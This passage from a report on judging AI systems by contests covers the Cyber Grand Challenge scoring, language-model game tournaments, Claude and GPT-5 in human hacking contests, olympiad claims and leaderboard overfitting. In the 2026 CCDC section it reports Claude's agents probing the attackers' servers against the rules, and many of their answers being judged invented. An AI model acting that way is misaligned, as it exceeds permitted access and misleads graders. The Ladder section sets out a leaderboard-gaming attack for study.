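The last row means that an entrant could have come third and won $750,000 by switching on its machines and doing nothing. Fuzyll independently calculated a score of 258,500 for such an entrant, which would also have been third. Both calculations assume that any attack that worked on somebody would have worked on the idle system. They can't include attacks that teams held back because every rival had already patched. An idle system couldn't have reached the final, though, because in the qualifying event the organisers ran their own attacks and gave zero to anyone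 who blocked none of them.

Fuzyll still considers the design sound, and argues that an idle entrant would have done well only because the real systems were so incomplete. This is partly right, since prompt patching would have been worthwhile if they had broken into 60 services instead of 20. But the value of a good patch therefore depended on how well six other systems could attack, so the final was a poor measure of patching. Price and colleagues suggest that running the organisers' attacks in the final, as in qualifying, might have shown patching ability better. Collegiate cyber defence contests get a similar effect by employing experienced attackers. The AI Cyber Challenge later tested patches against proofs from both the teams and the organisers.

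### How Mayhem won

Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won although it stopped working properly halfway through. It captured its last flag in round 49. Fuzyll attributes the failure to Mayhem taking too long to receive data, and Team Shellphish describes it as offline for most of the second half.

| System | Points | Flags captured | Services it attacked successfully | Services on which it lost flags |
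|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 187 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 214 | 4 | 14 |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 402 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 265 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 392 | 9 | 16 |
| Jima | 246,437 | 22 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 210 | 6 | 17 |

While it worked, Mayhem broke into ten services, more than any other system. It patched only ten services in the whole contest, so it lost little to installing them. After the first 50 rounds it led Xandra by about 9,500 points, according to the round scores that fuzyll extracted.

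In the remaining 46 rounds, when it was mostly idle, Mayhem scored 125,028 points. Only Xandra scored more, with 126,566. Five working systems scored less because they kept losing points for patches that few attackers ever tested. Mayhem deserved to win on its first half, but its second half shows how little the score depended on what a system was doing. In the AI Cyber Challenge, by contrast, a system that crashed stopped scoring.

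Luck also makes the places below first doubtful. Nobody could have patched a service in its first round, so all seven systems should have had the same availability in those rounds, but their averages ranged from 0.982 for Mechanical Phish to 0.999 for Jima. Team Shellphish, which had an obvious interest in this argument, calculates that if the luckiest and unluckiest systems had swapped their luck, their scores would have moved by 3.2% relative to each other. That is more than the 2.9% gap between second and third place, and the gaps from there down to sixth were even smaller.

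Services could also slow each other down. After Mechanical Phish patched one service in round 39, the measured performance of all its earlier patches dropped, and the system withdrew them. Over the next three rounds, it scored about 4,900 points less than an idle system would have. MIT Technology Review's *Pentagon Bot Battle Shows How Computers Can Fix Their Own Flaws* reported a similar problem with a Rubeus patch, which worked but took computing power from other programs on the same machine.

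Some of the teams' tactics would never have appeared in a test without opponents. One system's attacks ended in an infinite loop, which used up the victim's processor time and could slow its other services. The fake flaw mentioned earlier could be reached in ordinary analysis tools but not on the contest's own hardware, so attacks on it always failed. Several teams hid back doors in their patches in case rivals copied the patches, but none did. Price and colleagues had shared the patches partly so that systems could find mistakes in each other's work, but found no case of a system exploiting a flaw that a rival had introduced by accident. Team Shellphish had avoided analysing rivals' patches in depth because they might contain traps for its tools.

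An organiser could have found some of these problems beforehand by playing the contest on paper with a team that only attacks, one that only defends and one that does nothing. Price and colleagues recommend this, and say they revised their own rules several times after doing it. Their analysis of the final's formula includes the idle team, but how well that team would do depended on how many services the real systems could attack, which nobody knew until they played.

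### Mayhem against human teams

Mayhem's prize included an invitation to the capture-the-flag final at DEF CON, a hacking conference. The game began the day after the machine final, and Mayhem played 14 of the world's best human teams for about 48 hours. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, predicted that any finish other than last would be shocking.

Mayhem came last in the 2016 DEF CON CTF with 72,047 points, according to *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) by LegitBS, the group that ran the event. The team just above it had 73,368, and the winners, PPP, had 113,555. These are corrected scores, because LegitBS had told some teams it would rerun attacks in later rounds but failed to do so. LegitBS also reports that Mayhem was ahead of some human teams many times during the game.

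Mayhem may have been much weaker than the 14th-place team, even though their scores were close. The game used the Cyber Grand Challenge format, in which every entrant gets points for keeping its services running, so even large differences in skill can produce similar totals.

The result may also somewhat understate Mayhem's ability. LegitBS had adopted the machine contest's format so that Mayhem could take part, but Mayhem's makers say in ForAllSecure's *The Hacker Mind Podcast* that the organisers had to build separate infrastructure that was only supposed to be compatible. They also say that DEF CON used about a dozen very hard programs at most, whereas the machine final had 82 services of varying difficulty. Machines gain most from speed when there are many easy targets. Still, the best explanation for last place is that the human teams were much better at hard problems, which Mayhem's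 earlier win over six other machines could not have shown.

### Language models in Kaggle's Game Arena

In August 2025, Kaggle and Google DeepMind opened Game Arena, a platform where AI models play games against each other. It began with a chess knockout tournament between eight general-purpose language models. They played four games per match and couldn't use chess engines. A model that gave an illegal move could try three more times before it lost the game.

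OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, beating xAI's Grok 4 in the final. Those twelve wins are good evidence that o3 was stronger than the opponents it met. The final alone would have been much weaker evidence, because one of two equal players will sweep four decisive games about one time in eight. Grok 4 had reached the final only after a tie-break against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gemini could almost as easily have taken second place.

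The first round measured the ability to produce legal moves as well as chess strategy. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 lost all its games to o3 because it couldn't produce legal moves. Keeping track of a board from text is a real skill, but a different input format might have changed the result, just as a different harness changed scores on ARC-AGI-3.

Kaggle bases its standing chess ratings on many more games, in which every model plays every other. In February 2026 it added poker and Werewolf, a game in which players talk to work out who is secretly on the other side. At that point Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the top chess ratings. Google owns Kaggle, so it was ranking its own products. It can't easily bias the result of a chess game, but whoever runs the platform chooses the games, the instructions and the number of attempts.

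Unlike chess, poker and Werewolf test how models deal with hidden information. They are also harder to score, because luck decides most short poker sessions and a model's result in Werewolf depends on its teammates.

The chess ratings are not good evidence of general ability. A thirty-year-old chess program, which could do nothing but play chess, would have beaten all eight models in the first tournament. Game results can still be useful when they agree across several very different games, because one narrow skill is less likely to explain the agreement.

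### SKATE

Games have fixed rules, which limit what they can test. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) lets the entrants write the tasks instead. Six language models played 50 rounds, and in each round every model wrote one question for all six to answer. The models were told in the prompt that they would earn points for valid questions and correct answers, which was meant to encourage questions that they could answer and their rivals couldn't.

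Every question was about what a short piece of code would output. Gould and colleagues ran the code to get the right answer, so they didn't need another model as a judge. The model that wrote the question also had to supply nine wrong answers. Each answering model chose from the right answer and three of the wrong ones, in random order, and repeated this with different selections of wrong answers until the estimate of its accuracy was stable. A filter rejected questions too similar to earlier ones by the same model.

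On each question, the more accurate model in a pair won, unless the two were less than five percentage points apart, which counted as a draw. Gould and colleagues turned these results into ratings with TrueSkill, which gives each player an estimated skill and a measure of uncertainty. An undefeated player therefore gets a high but finite rating.

Claude Sonnet 4 finished well ahead of the other five models, some of which were too close to separate. Gould and colleagues also ran a smaller game between the four weaker models, then gave those models' questions to Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4. The questions separated the two, and the ranking barely changed when the stronger models later added their own. Using weaker models to write tests for stronger ones would be very useful if it also worked across larger gaps in ability. Code helps because a model can write a program whose output it can't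 predict, and running the program gives the answer.

SKATE also found differences between models that the ratings did not show. On one question, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right every time and Sonnet 3.5 was always wrong, although Sonnet 3.5 had the higher rating. An evaluator could use such questions to look for specific weaknesses.

Gould and colleagues also report that models can write questions that favour themselves. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the pattern became clear only after they dropped the questions that the model that wrote them had failed to answer reliably. This selection would raise a model's average on its own questions even if it had written them at random. Giving models more information about their rivals' past results hardly changed the rankings, so there is little sign that these models were exploiting particular opponents.

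The ratings correlated moderately to strongly with other benchmarks. But with only six models, even a correlation of 0.8 falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Four of the six models also came from one developer. The results apply only to models working without tools, because any model that can run code will solve every question immediately. Gould and colleagues suggest using other tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can verify. They also warn that if all the models share a blind spot, perhaps none of them will write a question that reveals it.

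## Entering an AI system in a contest for people

An evaluator who wants a human baseline can enter an AI system in an existing contest for people. The organisers write new tasks anyway, the other competitors supply the comparison, and the deadline leaves little time to improve the system once the tasks are out. Anthropic gave similar reasons for entering its Claude models in seven security contests in 2025.

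Organisers write their rules for people. A limit of five members per team doesn't settle how many copies of a model may work at once, and a ban on outside help doesn't settle whether somebody may restart a crashed agent. Whoever enters the system often has to decide these questions, and the decisions can affect its ranking as much as the choice of model.

### Conditions to fix before the start

Entrants should publish their conditions before the contest, or at least give them to the organisers, because anyone who waits can report whichever version looks best. They should also list the contests they plan to enter, because reporting only the best result can make an average system look strong. If a system entered seven contests and was equally likely to finish anywhere from first to last, its best result would on average be 12.5% of the way down from first place.

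Whoever enters an AI system should give the exact model version and describe the harness, because changing the harness on ARC-AGI-3 moved the same model's score by at least 36 points. They should also say whether anyone may change the harness during the contest, since the result partly measures the engineers' work if they rewrite it overnight.

People who enter an AI system in a contest may only start the program, or they may also choose tasks, run the model's code, paste in error messages and suggest ideas. A team's label may not show how much they helped. The "AI-agent teams" at NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest on Hack The Box's platform, had people overseeing them, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026). More help doesn't always lead to better results. In one contest, autonomous agents came second overall, ahead of most human teams,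 according to Tang's *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026).

The number of copies mainly affects speed. If a contest has 20 challenges and an agent needs half an hour for each, one agent takes ten hours, while twenty agents working in parallel capture the same flags in half an hour. When ties go to the faster team, the time saved can move a team up many places. *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), by the consultancy Include Security, describes a contest of this kind. The winners ran several different models in parallel, with a small one for the easiest challenges, a slow one for the hardest, and a coordinating model that passed discoveries between them. Include Security concludes that winning such a contest takes more money.

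Computing budgets can be just as uneven. *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (Qweary, 2026) describes a student defence contest in which Anthropic gave each student team $100 to spend on Claude, while its own AI team had unlimited use. A large budget is fine if the aim is to find out what a system can do at all, but readers need to know the amount, because far fewer people can afford a result that costs $50,000 than one that costs $50.

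Internet access matters less when the tasks are new, since nobody can look up the answers. But competitors often post their solutions as soon as a contest ends, so a system that runs a day late with a search tool may find them. The entrant should record when each run started and whether the system could search.

Lengthening the time limit shifts the advantage from whoever solves the easy tasks fastest to whoever can still make progress on the hard ones. Submission limits matter when a system can't tell which of its answers are right, since each extra submission gives it another chance to submit a correct one.

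The last decision is who or what grades the entry. In a puzzle-style capture-the-flag (CTF) contest, a server accepts or rejects the flag, so the result isn't disputed. A mathematical proof needs a judge, who may give partial credit, and a developer that appoints its own judges is indirectly grading its own work.

### Claude's results as a set

Anthropic reported all seven contests, including two in which Claude solved nothing. Five were puzzle contests, and the other two belonged to the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), in which students keep a network running while a team of professional hackers working for the organisers attacks it.

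| Contest in 2025 | Type | Solved | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western CCDC qualifier, February | Defence, 8 hours | – | 10th of 28 |
| PicoCTF, March | Puzzles for high-school students | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| AI vs. Humans, March | Puzzles | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| Western CCDC regional, March | Defence, 16 hours over two days | – | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF, April | Expert puzzles | 0 | – |
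| DEF CON qualifier, April | Expert puzzles | 0 | – |
| Airbnb, June | Puzzles, by invitation | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

Anthropic says Claude often placed in the top quarter. According to the table, it did so three times out of seven. A company that wanted only good publicity could have announced just those three, which would have given readers a very different idea of what Claude could do in the spring of 2025.

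Claude and about 70% of the teams that entered PlaidCTF solved nothing, so the contest could not separate Claude from most of its human entrants, which is the opposite problem to saturation. The result does show that Claude, in the setup Anthropic used, performed below the strongest 30% of teams, even after numerous attempts. Anthropic expected Claude to do badly at the DEF CON qualifier a week later, and it did.

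Contest difficulty clearly had a large effect on these results, so the seven places are weak evidence about progress between February and June. The model may also have changed. Anthropic calls the entrant "Claude" throughout its account, but it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in late February and the Claude 4 models in May.

### A late start and an early lead

At AI vs. Humans, an Anthropic researcher who was moving into a new apartment started Claude 32 minutes late. The delay was only about 1% of the 48-hour contest, but speed broke ties. Claude finished 30th overall and fourth of eight AI teams. Anthropic subtracted 32 minutes from Claude's solving times and calculated that it would have come 22nd overall and first among the AI teams.

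With the times shifted, Claude kept up with the fastest human team for roughly the first 17 minutes. But an earlier start could not have raised it above 20th place, because 19 human teams had solved all 20 challenges.

The corrected place also doesn't fit Palisade's table, in which the startup agent CAI came 20th and would still have been ahead of Claude. The two organisations may have used slightly different standings, since Anthropic counts 161 teams and Palisade counts 158 that solved at least one challenge. Other entrants probably also had mishaps that nobody corrected for. Any account should therefore give the official place first, then the corrected one, labelled as an estimate.

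The Airbnb contest had teams of up to five people from technology companies. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days, and at least 35 teams overtook it.

Claude was in fourth place out of about 180 after an hour, and Anthropic could have reported that result if the contest had ended then. Claude quickly finished the tasks within its reach and gained little from more time, while the human teams were slower but kept solving harder challenges. A graph of the score over time is therefore useful both to evaluators who want to know how much routine work an AI can take over, which the first hour shows better, and to those worried about the most difficult attacks, for whom the final score matters more.

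### The effect of tools

During PicoCTF, Anthropic tried different ways of running Claude. Progress was slowest when a researcher typed the challenges into the ordinary Claude chat page and discussed them with the model. It was much faster when Claude could use Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with security tools. Human competitors use the same tools, so giving Claude access to them was hardly unfair.

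The approaches were tried on different challenges as the contest went on, so the comparison isn't controlled. But it is consistent with the larger gains from better harnesses on InterCode-CTF. Claude's 297th place also reflects a mixture of setups, some of them poor. With Kali Linux from the first day, Claude would probably have scored its points sooner.

In AI vs. Humans, Claude had tools that let it read the challenge files and submit flags by itself. The researcher started it, then went back to carrying boxes while Claude worked. This is strong evidence of autonomy, and Anthropic could provide it because somebody had recorded what the researcher was doing.

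### Fish on the login screen

One server in the 2025 Western regional played an animation of an aquarium, drawn in text characters, whenever anyone logged on. A person would have been amused and carried on, but the animation filled Claude's context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The harness then summarised the text and passed the summary to a fresh copy of Claude, which had no record of the attempt to log on, and Claude never got into the server.

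A harness that cut off long outputs, as the InterCode-CTF harnesses did, might have prevented this. The failure therefore reflects Claude's harness more than Claude's knowledge of security. It is still a weakness of the system that entered, and an attacker who knew about it could deliberately flood the screen with output.

Summaries caused trouble in the CCDC qualifier as well. Anthropic had told Claude to write down its progress whenever its context window was nearly full. This generally worked, but Claude eventually stopped working and drifted into something like philosophical musing, for reasons Anthropic does not fully understand. Short benchmark tasks would probably never have revealed this problem, because it appeared only after hours of continuous work.

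### Defending a network against people

Claude competed under different conditions from the students in both defence contests, and some of the differences helped it while others hurt it. In the February 2025 qualifier, the attackers were less aggressive towards Claude than towards the human teams, which makes its 10th place look better than it was. But Anthropic had also accidentally given it an outdated version of the tool it used to run commands. In the March regional, Claude had better tools, and copies of it took separate roles such as incident response. It didn't have to defend physical equipment such as security cameras, because Anthropic couldn't reproduce the students' exact setup. It isn't possible to say where Claude would have placed under the same conditions as the students.

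Anthropic entered the Western regional again in March 2026, this time with 30 to 40 agents, and came fifth of nine. Qweary, who was on the attacking side, wrote an account of the event. As before, the AI team did not have to look after physical devices, which this time were a camera, a thermal printer and a control panel for a simulated power plant. It still kept fewer services running than most student teams.

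It was strongest in the business tasks that the organisers hand out during the contest. Qweary believes that it answered more of them than all the other teams combined, but the organisers judged over half of its answers to be nonsense, invented or incomplete. A single overall rank does not show this, so a company deciding whether to let such a system defend its network would want separate figures for uptime and the quality of the written work.

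The attackers also found a weakness that no fixed task would have tested. Claude had printed them a boastful letter, and they replied with a hint to look more closely at its own services and files. Soon afterwards, another attacker took down its router. While restoring services, the agents began shutting some of them off again, apparently because they believed the attackers had got into them. They eventually corrected this, but lost a lot of time. Qweary wrote the reply's main points and so has a reason to credit it for the shutdowns, and the router failure makes it harder to tell what caused them. The agents also broke the rules by probing the attackers' own servers, and the organisers had to intervene.

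At the national final in April 2026, Anthropic's team of up to 32 agents came seventh of 11, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times. The AI team had little help from Anthropic's staff. Each student team had eight members, but comparing the team sizes isn't very meaningful, since a copy of a model costs much less than a person and may do much less.

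This time the AI team may have faced heavier attacks than its rivals. Two of the seven attackers in Las Vegas focused on it, while the other five covered ten student teams. Both men relied so heavily on Claude Code that they could leave it attacking while they were away, so the number of attackers is only a rough measure of how heavily a team was attacked. It would be fairer for the attackers to try the same list of attacks on every team before improvising.

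Claude's middling places (sixth of nine, fifth of nine and seventh of 11) don't rule out an improvement in its defence over the year. The 2026 regional had a much larger network than the earlier events that season, the national teams had all won regional contests, and some of the students were using Claude themselves.

### GPT-5 and the person who pasted in the tasks

Palisade used a much simpler arrangement when it entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live contests in 2025. The researchers either copied each challenge into ChatGPT with a four-sentence instruction or used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025, *GPT-5 at CTFs*). ChatGPT's solution sometimes failed, but it fixed the mistake at the next attempt after someone showed it the error message.

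| Contest | Place among teams that solved at least one challenge |
|---|---|
| ASIS CTF qualifier | 25th of 368 |
| CorCTF | 49th of 474 |
| snakeCTF qualifier | 43rd of 518 |

ASIS was one of the year's most highly rated contests, and 715 teams had registered. Like Claude at Airbnb, GPT-5 ranked higher early in the contest than at the end. It was in the top three for a third of the contest.

The person's contribution was small but necessary. All three solutions that Reworr and colleagues analyse took two requests, so the model needed at least one further message each time. Relaying an error message to the model requires no knowledge of security, and a simple program could have done it. The results are therefore good evidence that GPT-5 could solve these challenges, but weaker evidence that it could have competed without supervision. Palisade published the full transcripts, so readers can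 check how much its staff contributed.

One of the three was a cryptography challenge called Empties. The organisers supplied 19 signed messages and the program that had signed them, and entrants had to recover the secret key. The program hid the key by combining each message with random bits, but only about 42% of those bits were ones. A single observation of a key bit was therefore right about 58% of the time, and the messages provided 760 observations of each bit, enough to tell ones from zeros. GPT-5 found and exploited this bias in 35 minutes. Only 32 teams solved the challenge.

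Reworr and colleagues compare those 35 minutes with a median of 5 hours 52 minutes for the human teams. The two times aren't directly comparable, because the human time runs from the release of the challenge until the team solved it and so includes meals, sleep and work on other challenges. The fastest team took 25 minutes, so the typical team probably spent much less than six hours working on Empties.

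### Codegate in July 2026

Codegate is a large international hacking contest in Seoul. Its 2026 final included an AI system developed by KAIST, a South Korean research university, and the Codegate Security Forum. The system competed by invitation, while the 20 human teams had come through a qualifying round with entrants from 88 countries (박, 2026, *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*).

KAIST's AI system entered a hacking contest under clearer conditions than in most of these cases. It had to analyse the challenges, plan and look for flaws with no human intervention, according to 김 (2026) in *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*. The final ran for 24 hours, and each challenge lost value as more teams solved it. The system was 18th an hour after the start and seventh three hours later, after ranking higher for a while. 유 (2026) reports in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that it finished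 18th of 21.

The afternoon scoreboard alone would have given a very different impression. An official from the company running the event told 김 that many teams had already solved challenges but were holding back their answers to check them. The scoring rule may also have hurt the AI, because a fast system that mostly solves common challenges loses the most points as other teams catch up.

The KAIST system's 18th place out of 21 at Codegate isn't comparable to GPT-5's 25th out of 368 at ASIS, because almost everyone at Codegate had got through a qualifying round, while anybody could enter ASIS. Without the number of challenges the KAIST system solved, its place is also poor evidence of what it could do.

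### AI at DEF CON in 2026

Mayhem came last in the DEF CON final in 2016. New organisers wrote rules on AI for the 2026 contest. According to 이, in *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록*, the May qualifier penalised teams that solved challenges with AI alone, but the August final allowed AI without restriction. The ranking 이 gives ranks only teams, not AI systems. Every finalist could combine people and models however it liked, so the ranking can't show how far AI would have got by itself.

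Even the qualifier's narrower rule must have been hard to apply. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) describes how a joint Brazilian team, which came 28th of 686, declared its work "human-led". For one challenge, its members typed out network data from photographs of paper strips, but the part containing a login cookie was missing. A person realised that a checksum, a number computed from the whole message, still limited what the missing characters could be. This approach needed the right timestamp, which an AI agent worked out at a teammate's request. The declaration seems fair, since people chose the direction, but it would be hard to say how much of the credit for that flag belongs to the AI.

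Separate divisions avoid the problem. UMassCTF, a university contest, added an "Old Fashioned" division in 2026 because agents were clearing the easy and medium challenges. At the other extreme, AI Village's *HalCTF*, a side contest at DEF CON, only let people build agents, which then had to attack the targets alone. A contest like HalCTF measures what agents do without human help during the attack, but the organiser has to run the same challenges with people to get a human baseline.

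### The mathematical olympiad

Reworr and colleagues compare GPT-5's hacking with the gold medals that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently claimed in mathematics and programming. Those claims were based on quite different kinds of grading.

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives school students six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Judges mark each proof out of 7, so a perfect score is 42. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five problems completely and scored 35, the minimum for a gold medal.

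Google DeepMind had arranged for the olympiad's coordinators to mark its model's proofs by the same standards as the students', and they confirmed the score. OpenAI appointed three former olympiad medallists, who had to agree on each mark. Its score was unofficial, but it is believable because OpenAI published the proofs, so other mathematicians could check them. Both models scored exactly on the gold boundary, where losing one mark would have meant silver, so the choice of judges could have mattered a great deal.

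Both companies said that their models had worked within the students' time limits and written their proofs in ordinary language, but neither published how much computing power it had used. Google DeepMind's model explored many lines of reasoning in parallel and was given general hints on olympiad problems, whereas students cannot reason in parallel or use notes. The olympiad's official markers confirmed Google DeepMind's proofs, but its president said that the organisers could not validate the companies' methods, their computing power or whether people had helped.

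The year before, in 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard, but they needed up to three days for some problems, well over the time limit. People had also translated the problems into a formal language first. The proofs were correct, which showed that a machine could solve such problems, but it remained unclear whether one could have competed in the olympiad.

In 2026 the claimed scores rose to full marks. When first reported, they were the companies' own claims, like OpenAI's score in 2025 and unlike Google DeepMind's, which the coordinators had confirmed. A perfect score leaves less room for generous marking to change a medal, but it is still self-reported until the coordinators confirm it. It also doesn't show the time, computing power or number of attempts the system needed, so those have to be checked separately.

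### The 2025 programming final

In the final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students share one computer for five hours. A program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests, so there is little room to dispute the grading. The 2025 final had 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 12 | 10 |
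| Place it would have taken | 1st | 2nd |
| Who judged the programs | The contest's judging system | The contest's organisers |
| Time | The same five hours | Five hours, starting ten minutes after the students |
| Computing power | Not published | Not published |

These results are better supported than OpenAI's olympiad score because both companies took part under the organisers' supervision. But neither was an official contestant, so the table gives the places they would have taken.

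GPT-5 produced 11 of OpenAI's 12 solutions, and an unreleased experimental model produced the last one. Crediting GPT-5 with a perfect score would therefore have been wrong, although its 11 would still have matched the best students' total.

The problem that the experimental model solved was the hardest of the set and took nine submissions. The ICPC adds 20 minutes to a team's total time for each wrong submission on a problem that the team later solves, so eight failures would add 160 minutes. Total time only breaks ties between teams that solved the same number of problems, and OpenAI would have come first regardless. OpenAI would have solved 11 problems if the contest had allowed only one submission for each.

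Sharing one computer seriously limits the three students, who have to take turns typing and testing, while an AI system can work on all 12 problems at once. The comparison is a fair test of what each side can produce in five hours, but it doesn't show which is more efficient.

### A checklist for reporting an entry

Anyone who reports an AI system's result in a contest for people should give:

- The official place and score first. Any corrected figure, such as Claude's 22nd place, comes second, with the method of correction.
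- Every contest entered in the same period, including the zeros.
- The exact model, and which model solved what if there were several.
- The harness, with its tools, memory and limits, and any change made to it during the contest.
- Everything that people did after the start, down to pasting in an error message. Full logs are better than a label such as "autonomous" or "human-led".
- The largest number of copies that ran at once.
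- The money or computing power spent, including on failed attempts, and any AI budget that the human teams received.
- Whether the system could search the internet, and when it started and finished relative to the release of the tasks.
- The score over time as well as at the end, with the number of tasks solved.
- The number of submissions for each task, and the penalty for wrong ones.
- Any task, device or attack that the system was spared, and any that it alone had to face.
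- Who graded the work and who chose the graders.
- What the organisers confirmed. They may have checked the answers, the place or the conditions, and confirming one of these doesn't confirm the others.

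## Running leaderboards in public

Most organisers publish a ranking and update it during the contest. Entrants who can see how far behind they are have a reason to keep working. Publishing results lets outsiders check them. Fuzyll could work out what an idle entrant would have scored in the Cyber Grand Challenge only because DARPA had released the data for every round. Rankings are also easy to understand. An official who has never heard of InterCode-CTF knows what it means for a machine to beat most of the human teams in a hacking contest.

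Public leaderboards also change how entrants and companies behave. Entrants work on whatever raises the displayed score, whether or not it improves the system. Companies that might lose stay away, and those that win choose which ranking to advertise, and on which date, as the makers of bug-hunting tools did with HackerOne's boards. Organisers can reduce score-chasing by controlling how much a leaderboard reveals.

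### How scores give away the answers

Random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no items have an expected score of 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The best of 1,000 random submissions will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so the top score on the leaderboard will be roughly 55%, even though the same answers would score 50% on new items.

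An entrant can do much better by combining submissions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple attack:

1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that scored at least 50%.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of those sets gave.

Each of the sets that the attacker keeps is right slightly more often than chance, about 51.3% of the time in this example, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. With *k* random submissions and *n* items, the final score is roughly Φ(√(*k*/π*n*)), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations above its mean. For 1,000 items this gives:

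| Random submissions | Best single score | Score of the majority vote | Either one on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53.6% | 55% | 50% |
| 200 | 54.3% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 71% | 50% |

### Hidden test sets and submission limits

Kaggle protects its final rankings by dividing the test items into a public and a private part. It releases them all shuffled together and without answers, so entrants don't know which items are which and have to submit predictions for every one. During the contest, the leaderboard shows only scores on the public items. After the deadline, Kaggle ranks entrants on the private ones. The attack doesn't help an entrant in that final ranking, but it can still make the public leaderboard badly wrong during the contest.

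Limiting submissions weakens the attack. Cutting them from 1,000 to 50 lowers the majority vote's score from 71% to 55%. A limit does less to reduce the effect of luck, since the best single score falls by only 1.5 points.

Organisers can also round the scores they display. Blum and Hardt show that rounding doesn't stop the attack unless it is coarser than about 1/√*n*, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 items. Kaggle rounded to 0.00001 at the time. Rounding coarsely enough to stop the attack would leave many of the leading teams tied.

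### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt propose showing a team a new score only when it has clearly beaten its own previous best. The organiser chooses a step size *η* and does the following with each submission:

1. Calculate its error rate on the public items.
2. Compare this with the error rate already on display for that team. A first submission always counts as an improvement.
3. If the new error rate is lower by more than *η*, display it, rounded to the nearest multiple of *η*.
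4. Otherwise, leave the old figure on display and reveal nothing about the new one.

Suppose *η* is 1 percentage point and a team's displayed error rate is 20%. A submission with an error rate of 19.4% changes nothing. One with 18.7% beats the old figure by more than a point, so the board shows 19%. The next has 18.2%, which isn't below 18%, so the board still shows 19%.

The algorithm works because entrants learn almost nothing from most submissions. A team's score on the board changes only when its error rate falls by at least a set step. If the step is 1 percentage point, the score can change only about a hundred times, however many submissions the team makes. This limits how closely anyone can fit their answers to the test.

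Under the attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error grows at least in proportion to √*k*, where *k* is the number of submissions, while the Ladder's worst error grows only with the cube root of log *k*. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies √*k* by 10 and the cube root of log *k* by about 1.26.

A good step size is hard to choose before a contest, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets its own. It compares the new submission with the team's best one item by item and takes the standard deviation of the differences. The board shows the new score only if the improvement is larger than that standard deviation divided by √*n*. Suppose two submissions differ in correctness on 40 of 1,000 items, which makes the threshold about 0.6 points. If the new one is right on 26 of the 40, it has improved by 1.2 points, and the board shows its score. If it is right on 22, it has improved by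 only 0.4 points, and the board doesn't change.

This version resisted the attack in a simulation with 4,000 public items. Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle contest, in which 200 teams had predicted the quality of photographs. Replacing Kaggle's leaderboard with the Ladder moved only a few of the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. So the Ladder does little harm in an honest contest, though this one had little overfitting for it to prevent.

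The Ladder's main weakness is that one person can open many accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also hides small but real improvements, which may discourage entrants who are making steady progress.

### What happened in 120 Kaggle contests

Ordinary entrants rarely behave like the attacker, though the attack shows what could go wrong. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at 34 that Kaggle scored by the share of correct answers. Over all submissions, public and private scores agreed closely in every one of these contests except one, in which the organisers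 had not divided the items at random.

Among the top 10% of submissions, two more contests had large gaps. One used brain recordings from only seven people, and the other had just 90 public items. In the other contests, the gaps were typically below 1 percentage point but still larger than chance would produce, especially among the best submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred.

A gap of less than a point matters little for measuring progress, but it can decide a prize. In the photograph contest, Blum and Hardt compared the public leader with the next nine submissions on the private items. Only two of the nine differed significantly from it.

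Sculley and colleagues say findings like these surprised them. They also cite a test of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years, in which models kept nearly the same ranking on new images. Blum and Hardt offer a possible explanation. Entrants are in effect following the Ladder voluntarily if they use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest attempt is well above the last one.

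Overfitting is probably also milder when the data contain a real pattern to learn. In an experiment in *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), an attack on a fully open leaderboard caused strong overfitting when the researchers had scrambled the correct answers, but only moderate overfitting on real data. Automatic tuning of a model's settings can similarly choose settings that look better on the tuning data but do worse on new data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports no such effect in about 60% of runs, but it did occur in the rest.

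The four largest of the 34 contests each had between 3,171 and about 530,000 public items, so the results offer only weak reassurance about contests for AI agents, which often have a few dozen tasks or fewer.

### The AssetOpsBench challenge

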